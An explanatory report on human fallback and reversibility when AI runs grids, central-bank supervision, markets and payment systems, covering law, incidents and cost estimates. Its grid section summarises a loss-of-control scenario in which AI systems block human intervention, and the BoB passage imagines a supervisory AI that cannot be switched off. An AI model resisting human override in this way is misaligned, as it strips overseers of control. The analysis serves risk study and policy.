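The people who can run the grid manually may be the hardest part of the fallback to keep. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate whatever they can in factories and power stations and leave the rest to people. The workers must then watch a machine that almost always works, and take over when it doesn't.

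Bainbridge saw several problems with expecting people to monitor an automated system and take over when it fails. Physical and mental skills decline without use. People's attention also drops within about half an hour when they watch a screen on which nothing happens. When they have to act, they need time to work out the state of the system because they haven't been controlling it. They also need more skill than normal operation requires, because something unusual has gone wrong.

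Controllers get less practice at handling disturbances as the automation improves. Suppose a control room has 40 controllers and deals with 400 disturbances a year, so each controller handles about ten. If an AI system takes over 99% of them, the four that remain each year are probably the hardest, and each controller handles one every ten years on average.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of operators after automation can give a false sense of security, because they supervise the system with skills they learned by doing the job manually. Later operators never get that practice. A utility that tests its manual fallback two years after installing an AI system may therefore pass but learn little about how it would perform after twenty years.

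She suggested that staff run the process by hand for a short time on every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which people seldom have to take over, may need the most spending on training. Airlines accept this and regularly send pilots back to simulators, and grid companies train controllers on simulated blackouts. But nobody can program a simulator with a failure that nobody has thought of. A company under pressure to cut costs will also find it hard to justify paying for a skill that nobody has needed in years.

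Some skills, such as adjusting generators every few seconds, may not be worth keeping, because simple automatic devices do this better and can stay in place as a backup. The skills to protect are the ones these devices lack, like deciding which district to cut off or how to join two islands.

### What if the AI refused to give control back?

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation Apollo Research estimated the cost of such an event. They reviewed 130 works on the dangers of AI and found 12 scenarios concrete enough for a cost estimate. One, by Kalra and Boudreaux, concerns the electricity grid.

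In that story, utilities hand over much of the grid to increasingly powerful AI systems with a slightly wrong goal. The systems impose longer and longer blackouts to balance supply and demand. People buy batteries, which adds to demand, so the systems restrict battery production. By 2028 some of them block human intervention entirely. They cut off military bases as inefficient users, and China threatens to intervene. Countries finally remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services have deteriorated and there is unrest.

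The scenario doesn't specify how much electricity people go without, so Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months. Their calculation is

cost = share of demand unmet × three months' demand × loss per megawatt-hour.

The EU and the United States together use about 6,570 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 1,640 in three months. The estimate uses a loss of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, a range for outages of 8 to 16 hours. This is many times the price of electricity because it includes losses such as missed work and spoiled food.

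| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Electricity not supplied | 82 TWh | 246 TWh |
| Loss per megawatt-hour | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total cost | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The average of the two totals is $2.26 trillion. (The published table mistakenly gives the low figure as "$0.82 billion".) Using the middle value of each range would give about $2.05 trillion, so the method of averaging doesn't matter much. The rate per megawatt-hour is less certain. Over three months, people could buy generators or move their work to hours when they had power, which would lower the loss. But hospitals, water supplies and food distribution might start to break down, which would raise it.

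The estimate grows in direct proportion to the length of the disruption, so it depends largely on how long people take to regain control. Each day costs about $25 billion. A week would cost about $170 billion, and a fallback that shortened the disruption by even a few days would save tens of billions of dollars. By comparison, Spain and Portugal went without at most 0.47 terawatt-hours of electricity, assuming no customer regained power until the restart was complete. The scenario's low case involves a shortfall about 175 times as large.

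None of these figures measures how likely the scenario is, and Stix and colleagues explicitly decline to estimate the likelihood of particular scenarios. The expected cost would be about $2.3 billion a year if the annual chance were one in a thousand, but about $23 million a year if it were one in a hundred thousand. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would choose very differently in the two cases.

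Several unlikely things would have to happen together. Utilities on two continents would have to let AI act instead of advise. The systems would have to fail in a similar way at about the same time, which is more plausible if they share a model. They would also have to keep engineers away from the switches for weeks, which even hackers in Ukraine couldn't do for a day. A utility could make this lockout harder by keeping manual switches that no computer can override. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access its task requires. A forecasting system, for example, needs to read measurements but not send commands.

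The record of past cyberattacks on grids is weak evidence about the risk of delegating control to AI. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week to cause $100 billion in damage, roughly ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. But some of the usual reassurance about grids comes from how hard they are to break into, and an AI system that utilities had installed themselves would already have access and permission to operate the equipment.

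Stix and colleagues classify the scenario as a "bounded" loss of control, meaning that people can contain it, although perhaps with great losses. It would be a disaster, but the AI systems would stay in power permanently only if they could prevent people from rebuilding a grid without them.

### Montana's two versions of a fallback law

In 2025 Montana came close to requiring utilities to keep a working alternative to AI. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was mainly about limiting the state's power to restrict private use of computers, but it also had a section on AI in critical infrastructure. Legislators rewrote that section before the governor signed the bill on 16 April as the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

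| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the AI off | The company using it must be able to disable its control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time" | No such duty |
| Working without it | The company must have a fallback and a plan to continue operating | No such duty |
| Risk management policy | The company must review and test it every year | The company must develop a "reasonable" one after deploying the AI |
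| AI systems covered | Any that control a facility in whole or in part | Only those that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |
| Federal rules | No exemption | A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough |

The original text was unusual, since Perez found no such duty in any of the laws he examined. The bill would have made companies test their plans and take into account that switching off an AI system can itself cause disruption. The main argument for the bill is that a utility pays for the fallback but gets only part of the benefit, since a blackout costs its customers far more than the utility loses in sales. Without a legal duty, the utility will probably spend too little on the fallback.

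The original is also open to fair objections. It left "reasonable" undefined, and a reasonable time might be a fraction of a second for one function and a week for another. A small rural utility that bought a system because it couldn't hire enough people might find the system too expensive to staff. Some AI may be safer than the people who would replace it. A means of disabling an AI system also gives hackers something to attack. Large power companies already have to meet federal reliability standards, which a state rule could duplicate.

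The enacted version avoids most of these problems by letting each company decide what its risks are. The company must consider a recognised framework, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's, which experts can update faster than legislators can amend a law. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, generally favoured light regulation. He said that most states were going in the wrong direction "because of fear-mongering", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

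The enacted version, however, is a weak guarantee of reversibility. The federal framework recommends having a way to deactivate an AI system, but a company only has to consider the framework. It can write the policy after the AI is running, by which time it may have let some of its controllers go. The act doesn't define a "consequential decision", and it excludes AI that does a "narrow procedural task" or prepares an assessment for someone else. Much of the AI that utilities now use for forecasting and advice would probably fall outside the act.

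Another change has received less attention. Under both versions, the state may restrict the use of computers only to serve a compelling government interest. The original's examples of such an interest included making sure that people could shut down the AI at a critical facility and return the facility to human control. The enacted text replaced this example with making sure that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a future legislature could still argue that a shutdown requirement serves a compelling interest, but it would have to defend that requirement in court without the original wording.

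### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is stricter. It treats AI as "high-risk" when used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of these systems must let the people overseeing them override them and shut them down, with a stop button or something similar. The systems must also record events automatically, which would help with the problem that Wilden's expert described.

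According to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), grid companies that use such a system must also take suitable technical and organisational measures, have enough qualified staff to supervise the AI, report serious incidents, and keep proper documentation.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready. The bodies writing the standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Other rules already apply to grid companies, including EU laws on cybersecurity and the resilience of critical infrastructure.

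The amendment also changed the meaning of "safety component". A system no longer performs a safety function if its maker intends it only for purposes such as optimising performance or automating a process. But the new definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, also covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", so it can still include an AI system that a supplier sells as a cheaper way to run a grid. Bayern Innovativ concludes that AI for load distribution, grid stability and switching is still high-risk. The status of forecasting AI is less clear, because a bad forecast can leave a grid short of power on a cold evening, but controllers and reserves would normally prevent any harm.

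The European rules go much further than Montana's on the ability to stop an AI system, but they do less to make sure that a company can manage afterwards. A grid company could install a stop button, train a few supervisors to use it, and still have too few controllers to run the network by hand. EU rules from 2017 require plans for restarting a grid after a blackout, and a company that keeps those plans up to date will keep some of the people it needs. But the plans deal with a loss of power, so a company could follow them perfectly and never test whether its staff can run the grid for a month without AI.

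## Automated markets and AI in financial supervision

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects banks and investment funds, and the central banks and regulators that supervise them, to rely more and more on AI until nobody can switch the systems off safely. A stock exchange can halt trading while people work out what has gone wrong, which is one reason to think that letting AI make decisions is safer in financial markets than in electricity grids, but Danielsson doubts that this safeguard will last.

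### How a central bank could come to depend on BoB

VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, a column by Danielsson and colleagues, describes an imagined system called BoB, short for the Bank of England Bot. BoB starts with jobs such as gathering information and making forecasts, where it saves money and its mistakes do little harm. It does them well, so the Bank gives it harder ones, like assessing the risks commercial banks take. No one ever has to decide that BoB should be in charge of financial stability. Danielsson and colleagues explain that "trust creeps up on us," as it did with online banking.

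Senior officials might try to stop this by letting BoB advise but not decide. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, think that rule would fail. They expect AI to spread "by stealth" even in institutions that would rather adopt it slowly, because it costs less and performs better. BoB would also build its own model of the financial system, which the officials might not be able to follow. If BoB recommended one plan as sensible and predicted that all the others would lead to disaster, they would have little choice but to accept its advice.

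Suppose that during a crisis BoB recommends letting a bank fail, and officials are convinced that this would bring down several others. They want to switch BoB off, and the Bank still has the legal right to remove it. But the Bank can't do so in practice, because BoB worked so well for years that the Bank let its other contingency plans lapse, and BoB now performs functions that the Bank can't interrupt. The column concludes that a BoB responsible for the whole financial system "needs a kill switch, but probably will not get one."

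This would affect who holds power as well as how stable the system is, because a supervisor can restrict a bank's business or close it. If a bank challenges a human supervisor's decision in court, the supervisor has to explain the decision. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that an AI system might not be able to give a reason that a judge could assess. If the Bank rented BoB from a technology company, that company would gain some influence over every bank that BoB supervised.

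No central bank has gone through all these steps. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Danielsson and Uthemann relied on anecdotal evidence that authorities used AI mostly for routine forecasts, basic analysis and simple data processing. The last step is the easiest to avoid, because a central bank has no competitor to undercut it and can pay for a fallback more easily than most companies. It would still have to keep its staff in practice, which is as hard there as in a grid control room.

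### Why a good record might mean little

BoB would earn its reputation on work that differs from managing a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish microprudential supervision, which deals with everyday matters such as fraud, consumer protection and risk management at a single bank, from macroprudential supervision, which tries to prevent or contain crises that threaten the whole system. A shortened version of their assessment shows how conditions for AI get worse as the stakes rise.

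| Task | Data to learn from | Objectives | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks and consumer protection | Ample | Clear | Small |
| Risk management and routine forecasts | Ample | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, or severe market turmoil | Rare | Complex | Severe |
| Global financial crisis | Very rare or none | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

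A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If the risk were the same every year, BoB would have about a 62% chance of working for 20 years without facing one at home. Its record could then look the same whether it would handle a crisis very well or make it much worse.

Developers could train BoB on other countries' crises, but each crisis differs in its details. Regulators didn't realise until the 2008 crisis had begun how much damage risky American mortgages could do once banks had packaged them into complex investments. Banks also change their behaviour in response to the rules. Some of the banks that reported the most capital before 2008, and so looked safest, failed. A bank seldom tells anyone how it would react to a panic, and may not know itself, so BoB can't learn this from the bank's past data.

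The objectives change too. The goal of preventing a crisis is too vague to settle which shareholders should lose their money or whether taxpayers should rescue a bank. Ministers, central bankers and the banks usually decide this in emergency meetings, and governments sometimes change the law to carry out the decision, as Switzerland did when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023. An AI system with a fixed goal might choose something that no person would consider. In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO beat human opponents in a naval war game partly by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could move faster.

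As Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge, people are also bad at predicting crises, and few central bankers have handled more than one. Today's models can also reason about new situations, which weakens the claim that AI needs many past examples. But the Bank would still have no good way to check BoB's judgment before relying on it.

### How AI could shorten a crisis

Banks normally try to make a profit, but in a panic they try to survive. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, reduce each bank's decision to running or staying. A bank that stays keeps its investments, or buys more while they are cheap. A bank that runs sells whatever it can, calls in loans and stops lending to other banks. If many banks run, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so any bank that expects others to run has a reason to run first.

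AI would let banks reach this decision much faster. If their systems classified a shock as minor, the banks would buy, and the market might recover before most people noticed. If the banks ran instead, selling that used to take days or weeks could happen in minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make markets calmer most of the time and extreme events worse.

Speed also removes a remedy for financial panics that has depended on persuading bankers. In 1907 the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a panic, and central bankers have since put similar pressure on bank executives. An AI system might sell everything before its owner could answer a call from the head of the US central bank.

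Financial crises have been getting faster even without AI. In March 2023 customers, many of them online, withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. Danielsson and Uthemann knew of no significant crisis that AI had caused, so they looked for evidence in earlier trading programs. Two events show how much the chance of stopping such programs depends on rules set beforehand.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

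In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. These figures come from the official findings, as reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly. The programs involved followed fairly simple instructions and were not AI in the modern sense.

At 2:32 in the afternoon, a fund manager's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index. It sold at a fixed fraction of the market's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers were becoming scarce.

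At 2:45:28 the futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading for five seconds, because further sales were about to push the price beyond a set range. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, buying interest had grown, and the price began to recover. The program that had set off the fall kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange therefore stopped the crash without switching off the program or knowing which one was responsible.

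Individual shares had no such pause. The US had rules for halting the whole stock market, but the fall wasn't large enough to trigger them. Trading firms stopped their own systems to check what was happening, and with few buyers left, some prices fell to almost nothing. The chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, told Congress that more than a quarter of exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, briefly lost over half their value.

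The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below those at 2:40. For a share priced at $40 at 2:40, they would have cancelled a sale at $15 but not one at $17. They could do this without recovering money from anyone because buyers and sellers in the US stock market then had three business days to exchange cash and shares. This delay worked like the waiting period that Perez recommends for AI agents. US markets have since cut the delay to one day, and a system that settled trades instantly would have none.

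Cancelling trades can also hurt traders. Someone who bought a share at $15 and quickly resold it at $30 could have the purchase cancelled but still have to deliver the share. Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash* quotes the official finding that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to buy and sell. Buyers might then stay away when prices are falling and they are most needed.

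CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. Exchanges have since added limits that block trades too far from recent prices. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause in futures trading had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. People need more than five seconds to read the news, even before they decide what it means.

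### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two years later, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its software. Its router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, which reactivated an old function that should no longer have been in use. The function couldn't detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more of the smaller ones.

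When the market opened on 1 August, Knight had 212 small customer orders to fill. According to the SEC, the router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million.

Knight owned the router and had the right to turn it off, but its staff didn't know what was wrong. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how they searched for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. Knight's risk-monitoring tool had no connection to the router and couldn't stop it. Automatic emails had warned of an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Finance Magnates' *A costly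 error* adds that Knight lacked adequate written procedures for such an incident.

A 2010 US rule already required brokers to have controls that catch erroneous or duplicate orders and enforce limits on their total exposure, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. A working limit of, say, $500 million might have stopped Knight's router within a few minutes. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for violating the rule, which the SEC had never enforced before.

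Most of Knight's trades stood. After the flash crash, exchanges had agreed on clearer thresholds for cancelling trades, which were meant to protect traders from absurd prices rather than to cover losses from a firm's own software errors. In an event affecting this many stocks, they would cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price, and only six stocks had trades that qualified. Knight's loss was roughly 7% of its unwanted positions, so most of the prices had looked reasonable to its counterparties.

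| | Flash crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop it | The futures exchange | Knight |
| How it stopped | An automatic rule paused trading | Staff eventually stopped the router |
| Time from start to stop | About 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Trades that exchanges cancelled | More than 60% from the earlier price | At least 30% from the reference price, in six stocks |
| Alternative in the meantime | Traders waited five seconds | Customers could use other brokers |

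Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that investors saved Knight from bankruptcy and that it later merged with Getco. The stock market kept operating without Knight, but a firm that handled most of the country's trades would have been much harder to replace.

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that either kind of stop would work well for advanced AI. A trading halt treats everyone the same, but switching off one AI system could leave its trades half finished while other systems react to its absence. Its strategy might also span several markets in ways nobody else understood. The Knight case gives this concern some support, because stopping the router left the firm with billions of dollars of positions to unwind. But they are too dismissive of halts when they call the one in 2010 the only one of note. US exchanges halted the entire stock market four times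 in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time, and it reopened without trouble.

### When firms rely on the same few suppliers

Banks have adopted AI quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a *Financial Times* report from June 2024 that only 6% of banks planned substantial use of it. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's most important banks were using generative AI by October 2026. The two figures measure different things. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that most of the banks' uses still involved little autonomy, but that AI agents were starting to get more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

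Few firms can afford to build advanced models, so most rent them, along with the cloud computing to run them. Even if the suppliers behave perfectly, firms that rent the same model may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 30 banks hold the same bonds, and each bank's AI has a 5% chance of misreading a piece of news and selling all the bank's bonds. If the banks use independent models, the chance that ten or more sell at once is about one in a million. If they all use the same model, the chance that all 30 sell at once is one in 20. The average number of banks that sell is 1.5 either way, so a regulator who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

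Real banks fall somewhere in between. They give models different data and instructions, and people have rushed to sell together for centuries without AI. Models can also learn from one another's behaviour, and in some cases they learn to keep prices high without an agreement. If the regulator rents the same model as the banks, it may overlook the same mistakes they do. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore advise authorities to use different systems from the firms they supervise and to consult several suppliers on important questions.

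Dependence on a supplier can concentrate power in a way that a crash caused by similar models may not, because the supplier may raise its prices, change its terms or withdraw the service. A government can also force a supplier to withdraw a service, as the US did with its order to Anthropic. A bank that switches to another model may still depend on the same cloud company, since several developers offer their models through the same clouds.

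Many of these weaknesses are older than generative AI. The first annual report under the EU's new technology rules attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade will pay, face pressure to use more than one cloud company (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*).

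AI agents also make responsibility harder to assign. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulation assumes a bank's employees understand the risks of its work and can control them. With an AI agent, the bank sets the goal and the agent chooses how to pursue it. The developer knows some of the model's weaknesses, but the bank may never hear about them, and the developer doesn't know how the bank will use the model. Other companies may also have modified the model before it reaches the bank.

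Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but extend regulation to the companies that supply it. They also think supervisors can't rely on reviewing decisions afterwards if agents carry them out immediately. Microsoft, which financial regulators in the EU and the UK now oversee as a critical supplier, funded their research.

### European and British rules for critical suppliers

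The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any outside technology that supports a critical or important function, so that they could leave the supplier without disrupting their business. They must identify alternatives, and test and review the plan. The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

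This is closer to practical reversibility than anything in the EU's AI rules for electricity grids, but switching suppliers can take too long. A bank may need many months to move a major system to another cloud, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to its two models almost at once. A promise to continue the service during a transition doesn't help if the supplier's own government forbids the service. An exit plan for AI would have to include another model that the bank could start using the same day.

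DORA also gives European authorities some control over suppliers that many firms depend on. The authorities named the first 19 on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that AI companies had shown interest in joining but that there was no timetable.

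A lead overseer can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations. It can fine a supplier for obstructing an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. That threat is credible only if the banks could manage without the supplier, so the authorities' power depends on the banks' exit plans. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, also report doubt about how much control European regulators can have over American cloud companies.

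The UK was slower to designate providers. Its rules for "critical third parties" took effect in January 2025, and MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that no company had been designated as the first anniversary approached. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) describes the Treasury's subsequent designation of the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July 2026.

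British regulators can make binding rules for these companies, so they have more formal power than the EU's overseers. But they can oversee only the services that the companies provide to the financial sector, and each bank remains responsible for its own contingency plans. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that the Treasury may add more companies, with no legal limit on the number.

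Both sets of rules are mainly about keeping services running. They could reduce the damage when a cloud company has a fault, but they do much less about 30 banks selling the same bonds because their models produce the same bad recommendation, which can happen even when every service is running.

### Would supervisors lose control sooner without AI?

Danielsson and Uthemann say competition will push banks to adopt AI whatever the central bank does. A supervisor without AI would keep its legal powers but be too slow to use them, so they don't conclude that supervisors should avoid it. They warn that the authorities risk becoming "increasingly irrelevant" and are already losing an arms race with companies that spend vastly more on AI.

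They propose that the authorities run their own AI systems, linked directly to those of the banks. The central bank's system could ask each bank's system how it would react to a sudden shortage of cash, combine the answers, and send the result back to see how the banks would react to one another. By repeating this, it could estimate what a rescue would do before committing money. Banks might try to exploit this by predicting disaster unless the central bank helps them, so it would need to vary its questions and compare the replies.

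Central bankers seem to accept that they have to adapt. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that they must adapt quickly. In November, European supervisors discussed changing their own working methods, according to Paperjam's *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*.

This is a good reason to use AI, but it doesn't remove the danger that Danielsson sees in BoB. A central bank that can understand the market only through its own AI is already most of the way to depending on it. Danielsson and Uthemann think few authorities will build their own systems, so they would probably share them with private companies, perhaps the same ones that supply the banks.

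Another of their proposals involves less dependence. A central bank could announce that it will automatically lend money or buy assets if prices fall by a certain amount. Banks' AI systems would then have less reason to join a rush to sell, because they would predict that the fall would stop there. People could write and debate this rule in advance, and ordinary software could carry it out within seconds, much as the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in 2010. But buying assets puts far more public money at risk than pausing trades does, and banks might take bigger gambles if they knew exactly when help would arrive.

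A fixed rule also can't deal with a crisis nobody foresaw, so the central bank would still need people to decide what to do. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing AI on simulated crises before trusting its advice. A central bank could run the same simulations with the AI switched off to find out whether its staff can still manage a crisis.

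## Government payment systems and international payments

People, not AI systems, made the decisions in the best-known recent disputes over who controls payments. In early 2025, a few newcomers gained access to the systems the US government uses to pay its bills. Over a longer period, the United States and Europe cut Iranian and Russian banks off from the network that most of the world's banks use. These cases help show whether access to a ledger gives someone power, and what can take that power away.

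### How a federal payment reaches a bank

Most US agencies can't send money themselves, so they instruct the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service to send it for them. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), the bureau made nearly 1.3 billion payments in fiscal year 2025, worth more than $6 trillion and making up over 88% of all federal payments. A few agencies have their own disbursing officials, but a state waiting for health care funding can't ask one of them to pay instead.

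A typical domestic payment goes through these steps:

1. An agency decides that it owes money and sends the bureau a file of payments.
2. The bureau checks the file, for example against a "Do Not Pay" list, and tells the agency about anything suspicious.
3. The agency decides whether to go ahead. One employee enters the batch of payments, and a different one, the certifying officer, confirms that they are legal and correct.
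4. The bureau checks that the certification is in order and sends the payments to the Federal Reserve, which transfers the money to the recipients' banks.
5. An accounting system records what the government has paid.

Several people can stop a payment. The agency can refuse to certify it, and the bureau can reject an uncertified batch. The bureau also has a procedure for removing a batch after certification. It screens some payments for sanctions and deducts debts the recipient owes the government. But the agency is mainly responsible for deciding whether a payment is proper, and the bureau carries out that decision.

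### What the DOGE team could do

On 20 January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and told agencies to give its central office "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems. Each agency also got its own DOGE team. Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* says that a top Treasury official refused to let the DOGE team into the payment systems and eventually lost his job. The official was David Lebryk, the Fiscal Assistant Secretary, who oversaw the bureau that runs those systems.

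Two members of the Treasury's team had access in the first weeks. *Opinion and Order* (Vargas, 2025), a judge's ruling in a lawsuit over that access, identifies them as Thomas Krause, the chief executive of a software company, and Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for Elon Musk's companies. Krause never had his own login, but he could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show him what was in it. On 13 February he took over the duties of Lebryk's old post and began supervising the staff who had been showing him the systems.

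The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, used the bureau's logs to reconstruct Elez's direct access. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) lists three systems whose data he could view, copy and print.

| System | What it does | What Elez's account could do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Automation Manager | Checks payment files and prepares them for payment | Read the data, including personal details |
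| Secure Payment System | Lets agencies certify payments | Read the data, and for about a day also change, add or delete it |
| Central Accounting Reporting System | Records payments for the government's accounts | Read data without personal details |

He could also read copies of the source code for two of these systems and for a third that handles grants. He could edit the copies, but he couldn't put an edited version into use.

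The bureau mistakenly gave Elez the right to change data. The requests for his access had switched several times between read-only and read-and-write permission, and nobody checked that the account matched what officials had meant to approve. GAO and the inspector general both found that staff made the error on 31 January and corrected it the next day, before Elez first logged in on 5 February. Vargas, writing only two weeks after the events, understood that Elez's account still had this right when he used the system under supervision that day. The audits are probably more reliable on this point, because the auditors had more time and could examine the logs. GAO found no evidence that anyone had changed payment data.

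On 30 January, however, Elez emailed a spreadsheet from the Treasury to two DOGE staff at another agency, the General Services Administration. It listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts they had received over three days from USAID, the US foreign aid agency. He did not have permission to send it. The file was password-protected, but he included the password in the same email, so GAO treated the file as unencrypted. The bureau's software missed the email because it mainly checked for personal data going to recipients outside the federal government. Staff found the email only when they examined Elez's laptop after he had resigned.

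GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented five of 14 security controls for people with this kind of access. Elez never completed the security training or signed the bureau's rules for using its systems. Staff assumed he had signed them because he had a bureau laptop.

The inspector general was less critical, calling the bureau's controls "generally adequate". The audit covered 20 users, and the bureau had followed its procedures for 19 of them. It also examined payments, and it included the international payments system instead of the accounting system on GAO's list. The inspector general noted that Elez had mistakenly been given the right to change data, but did not count this as a finding because he had never used it. The two audits agree on most of the facts. The bureau's usual controls worked fairly well for ordinary employees, but they were much weaker for someone who arrived with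 political backing and skipped the normal process.

### Seeing, stopping and rewriting payments

The DOGE team could mainly view payments, but this access soon helped others stop them. Trump had ordered a review of foreign aid, so the bureau and the team developed a way to find payments that the order might cover. From 31 January, staff searched incoming files for four account codes and copied any matches into a folder for the State Department to review. They did this by hand at first, and Elez then helped automate it.

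The process flagged few files in the period the court examined. On 7 February it flagged four, which the State Department cleared the same day. On 10 February it flagged another, which the State Department asked the bureau not to pay. The process interrupted no USAID payments, because the State Department had decided to review those before they reached the bureau. A government can stop its own agency's payments more easily by telling the agency not to request them than by intercepting them at the bureau.

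Control of the bureau matters more when the agency wants to pay and somebody else wants to stop the payment. A person who can search all the incoming files can then block payments to one programme or recipient and let everything else through. A few missing payments could go unnoticed for weeks by everyone except the people waiting for the money, whereas stopping every payment would cause an immediate crisis.

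Altering a payment would have been more serious, and harder to hide. Elez's account could have changed payment amounts in the Secure Payment System on 31 January if he had been able to log in. But the agency that requested the payment and the bureau's processing system have their own records, so someone who compared them could probably find the change. The inspector general found a weakness in this check. In 8 of 77 sampled batches, the bureau's two main systems had different labels for the same type of payment. These differences were harmless as far as officials knew, but routine mismatches make it easier to overlook a suspicious one.

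The three abilities also differ in how easily someone can reverse their effects. The bureau can release a stopped payment, although a clinic waiting for the money may have closed by then. To reverse a false payment, the bureau has to correct the record and get the money back. One agency accidentally submitted six batches of international payments twice, and recovering almost $300,000 took 38 days. Nobody can reliably take back information that someone has seen or copied. GAO could not establish what Krause had looked at, because the logs recorded only the employees who opened the systems for him.

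### How the courts responded

Nineteen states sued on 7 February, the day after Elez resigned and lost his access. On 8 February a judge issued an emergency order that kept political appointees out of the payment systems. On 11 February the court exempted senior Senate-confirmed officials, such as the Treasury secretary. On 21 February Judge Vargas replaced the emergency order with a preliminary injunction, which barred anyone connected with DOGE from Treasury systems that held personal or confidential financial data.

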